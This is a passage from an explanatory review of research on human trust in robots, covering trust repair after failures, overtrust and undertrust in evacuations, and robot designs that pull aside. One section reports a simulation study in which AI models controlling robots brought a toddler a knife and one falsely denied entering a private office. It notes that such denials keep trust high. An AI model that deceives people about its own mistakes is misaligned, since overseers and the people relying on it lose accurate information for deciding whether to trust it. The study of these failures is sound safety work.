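A longer explanation did no better. In a test with 116 people, the robot either gave the closest-exit message or described the emergency, its knowledge of the exits and its camera. 39% of people followed the robot after the long message and 42% after the short one, and those who read the long message took about 7.5 seconds longer to get out. A detailed explanation might help people judge whether the robot is right, but they have little time to use it during an evacuation.

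### What repairs trust, and whether it should

Since 2025, researchers have compared more kinds of message over repeated failures. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), participants in an online hospital game decided 60 times whether to let a robot deliver medicine by itself or steer it themselves. The robot succeeded 75% of the time. After a failure, it gave a short explanation, a long explanation that also described a remedy, an apology with a promise, or a denial that put the blame elsewhere.

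The researchers fitted a model in which a person's trust is either high or low at any moment, and inferred the level of trust from the person's choices. The table gives the estimated chance that trust would be high after each event.

| Event | If trust was high before | If trust was low before |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, then a denial | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, then a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then a long explanation | 74% | 10% |
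| Failure, then an apology and a promise | 67% | 4% |
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |

Denial was best at preventing a loss of trust, and the long explanation was the best message for restoring it. But a single successful delivery restored trust more often than any message. With only 16 people, the ranking of the messages could easily change in a larger study. No group had a robot that failed and gave no reason, so the table doesn't show whether the apology was better than silence.

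A more basic problem is that the game's scoring favored steering the robot over letting it work alone. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering earned a certain 30. At the robot's 75% success rate, letting it work alone earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points. The robot would have needed to succeed about 87% of the time to be the better choice. Yet the model estimates that people whose trust was high chose the robot in 91% to 100% of cases. Unless they valued being spared the work, they were relying on it too much, and every successful repair encouraged them to continue. Researchers who measure a repair only by how much trust it restores will count this as a success.

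Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, reports that denial sometimes left people with less trust than making no attempt to repair it, and that an apology in which the robot accepted blame worked better. It also finds that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate, and that trust drops especially sharply when a robot breaks a promise.

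This gives people some protection against a robot that keeps apologising. It helps less in an evacuation, where a person may make only one decision after the apology. Not all remedies are verbal. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (Nagy, Khavas and colleagues, 2025) found that compensation was the most effective response to a robot's repeated violations of trust. Compensation gives people something in return for the harm, but it doesn't necessarily make another mistake less likely.

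*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that the robot's performance had the strongest influence on trust, which rose quickly after a success and fell sharply after a failure. An apology made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable. Participants aged 18 to 24 soon lost the trust that the apology had restored. Most of the Georgia Tech and UC Merced participants were students, so those results may not show how long an apology would influence older people.

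### Attempts to lower trust

Telling people that a robot is faulty, the most obvious remedy for overtrust, did not stop them from trusting it too much in the cases where researchers tried it. All five people who heard that the Georgia Tech robot had broken down still followed it, the drone operators kept changing their answers for a robot that had introduced itself as fallible, and 59% of people at UC Merced followed a guide that had admitted getting lost.

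However, none of these experiments had a comparison group that met the same robot without the warning, so the warnings may have made some people less willing to follow it. Even if hearing about the breakdown made one person in three refuse to follow, a group of five would contain no refusers about one time in eight. To measure the effect, researchers would have to show everyone the same mistakes and warn only half of them.

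Someone who gets only a general warning that a robot can be wrong still doesn't know how often it is wrong, whether it is wrong now, or whether another exit would be safer. Under the rule for reasonable following, the warning should change their decision only if it makes the robot's route seem riskier than the alternative.

Researchers on Penn State's *CAREER* project, subtitled *No Time to Explain*, plan to study which situations and recent experiences lead people to trust a robot too much, develop ways for a robot to perceive this, and find commands and explanations that correct it during an evacuation. The project has $500,000 from the US National Science Foundation and runs from June 2021 to May 2027. According to Penn State, Wagner also leads a three-year, $762,000 project, with money from the US Air Force, on autonomous systems that recognise and prevent overtrust. The descriptions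 of both projects set out their aims but report no results.

Overtrust will be difficult to recognise, because following a robot does not prove that a person trusts it, and the robot may be unable to assess its own reliability. The Science Foundation project includes behaviours that let a robot assert authority. These might help it direct someone away from danger, but they could equally make people more likely to follow a bad instruction.

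*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* recommends a cruder trigger that does not require judging anyone's state of mind. After repeated errors, even as few as two, the robot would automatically start checking its actions, ask a person to confirm them, or switch to a safer fallback. This could suit a delivery robot whose errors somebody reports, but a guide robot in a fire may get no report until it has reached the wrong exit.

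Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026) argue in *Beyond Collision Avoidance* that legal liability and the complications of trust, including overtrust, largely rule out robots as authoritative guides. They propose that robots that happen to be in a building during an evacuation should keep out of people's way instead. They tested four ways of doing this with 56 people, who escaped from a virtual hotel along a 2.2-metre-wide corridor with four robots in it. For half of the participants, the corridor had niches in the walls.

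| What the robots did | Average rank (1 = best, 4 = worst) |
|---|---|
| Pulled aside, into a niche if there was one | 1.29 |
| Moved along the walls towards the exit | 2.25 |
| Stopped where they were | 2.91 |
| Drove down the middle by the shortest path | 3.55 |

People clearly preferred robots that pulled aside. These robots also left more room when there were niches, at least 1.66 metres on average compared with 0.81 metres without them. But Zhou and colleagues measured comfort, preferences and movement, not overtrust. Participants had practised the route and knew where the exit was, so they didn't need to follow the robots. A lost evacuee might well follow four robots that appear to be heading somewhere along a wall, even if their designers never intended them as guides. Robots that pull aside avoid that danger, but they also cannot lead people away from a blocked exit.

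A compromise would be a robot that guides people while it works and stops when it detects a fault. The virtual emergency experiments at UC Merced provide some support for this, because nobody headed for danger once the robot had shut down. But the researchers decided when the robot would stop. A real robot would have to detect its own error, or somebody else would have to notice it in time.

### A robot that does not know, or does not say, that it is wrong

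Recent simulations show why people cannot count on a robot to report its own faults. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved helpfully, honestly and harmlessly when given text descriptions of the situations, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much less safely. One of the smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

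A robot that has misread a scene in this way has no information that anything is wrong. It may tell people that everything is fine, and a test of its honesty would not reveal the problem, because the statement matches what the robot perceived.

Dishonesty is a separate obstacle. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1, a larger model, denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. In the hospital game, denial preserved trust after a failure better than any other response. If that result holds more widely, a false denial would keep people's trust high when it ought to fall.

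Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the simulations to bring out failures, so the 30% and 62% are not estimates of how often robots in real homes would behave this way. They also studied the models' behaviour, not how people respond to it. But the contrast with the text versions matters for any plan that relies on robots admitting their mistakes, because a model that gives the right answer when asked what it would do after a mistake may still fail to report one when it is controlling a robot.

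A robot that warns people about only some of its errors can also mislead them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot points the wrong way in 30 fires out of 100, recognises and announces half of those errors, and never gives a false warning. It then stays silent in 85 fires and is wrong in 15 of them, or about 18%. That is better than its overall error rate of 30%, but if a nearby exit sign is wrong only 10% of the time, people should still follow the sign. Someone who assumes that the robot would have announced any error will follow the robot instead, even though the sign is more reliable.

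Independent checks would make people less dependent on the robot's own account. For example, the building's smoke detectors could show that the robot's route was blocked, or a person watching through cameras could switch the robot off. These checks can also fail, but not necessarily for the same reason as the robot.

### When the robot is right and people ignore it

Anything that makes people more suspicious of robots may also lead them to ignore good advice from robots. This opposite error, called undertrust, means relying on a robot less than its abilities justify.

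A robot can lose people's trust without making a mistake. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot partner that helped them put out some of the fires. Halfway through, the robot declined to come when called because it was helping somebody else get out of the building. Half of the players learned only that the robot was busy, while the others also learned why.

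Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 during the game. After the refusal, the average fell from 8.1 to 4.3 without the explanation and from 8.0 to 4.7 with it, so the explanation did little at first to limit the loss of trust. By the end, trust had recovered to 7.9 among players who received the explanation but only to 6.2 among the others. The robot resumed helping after 30 seconds and worked normally from then on, which probably contributed to the recovery in both groups. The ratings don't show whether players would have stopped using the robot, because the game required its help with some fires.

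This result makes it hard to recommend that robots stop explaining themselves. An explanation can help people forgive a robot that acted correctly, but it can also persuade them to follow a robot that is no better than the others. Webb and colleagues' robot gave a true reason, while the robots in the online evacuations falsely claimed that their exit was closer. An evacuee usually has no time to check whether such a statement is true.

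Crowds can also draw people away from a robot that is giving correct directions. In the 2020 simulation, about 46% of participants who read the closest-exit message still followed the crowd, compared with 78% of those who saw no message. Both exits were safe, so neither choice did any harm. In a real fire, the robot might be directing people away from smoke-filled stairs that the crowd was running towards.

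People who trust a robot too little may be slow to regain trust, because once they stop using it they no longer see it succeed. In the hospital game, the model estimated that a person with low trust who steered the robot still had low trust afterwards in every case. This did little harm in the game, where steering earned more points, but with a better robot the same pattern would keep people from discovering how good it was.

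The harm from undertrust depends on how often the robot is right. Suppose 100 people face each of ten fires, the robot points the right way in nine of them, and a general warning cuts the following rate from 90% to 50% whether the robot is right or wrong. In the one fire where it is wrong, the warning saves 40 people from bad guidance. In the other nine, it leaves 360 more people to find their own way. With the illustrative losses from the 2013 paper on guidance robots (0 for a safe escort, 5 for searching alone and 20 for bad guidance), the warning prevents 40 × (20 − 5) = 600 units of harm and causes 360 × 5 = 1,800. A warning given only in the fire where the robot was wrong would prevent the same 600 units and cause no harm, but a person, or a system that doesn't rely on the robot's own judgement, would have to identify that fire.
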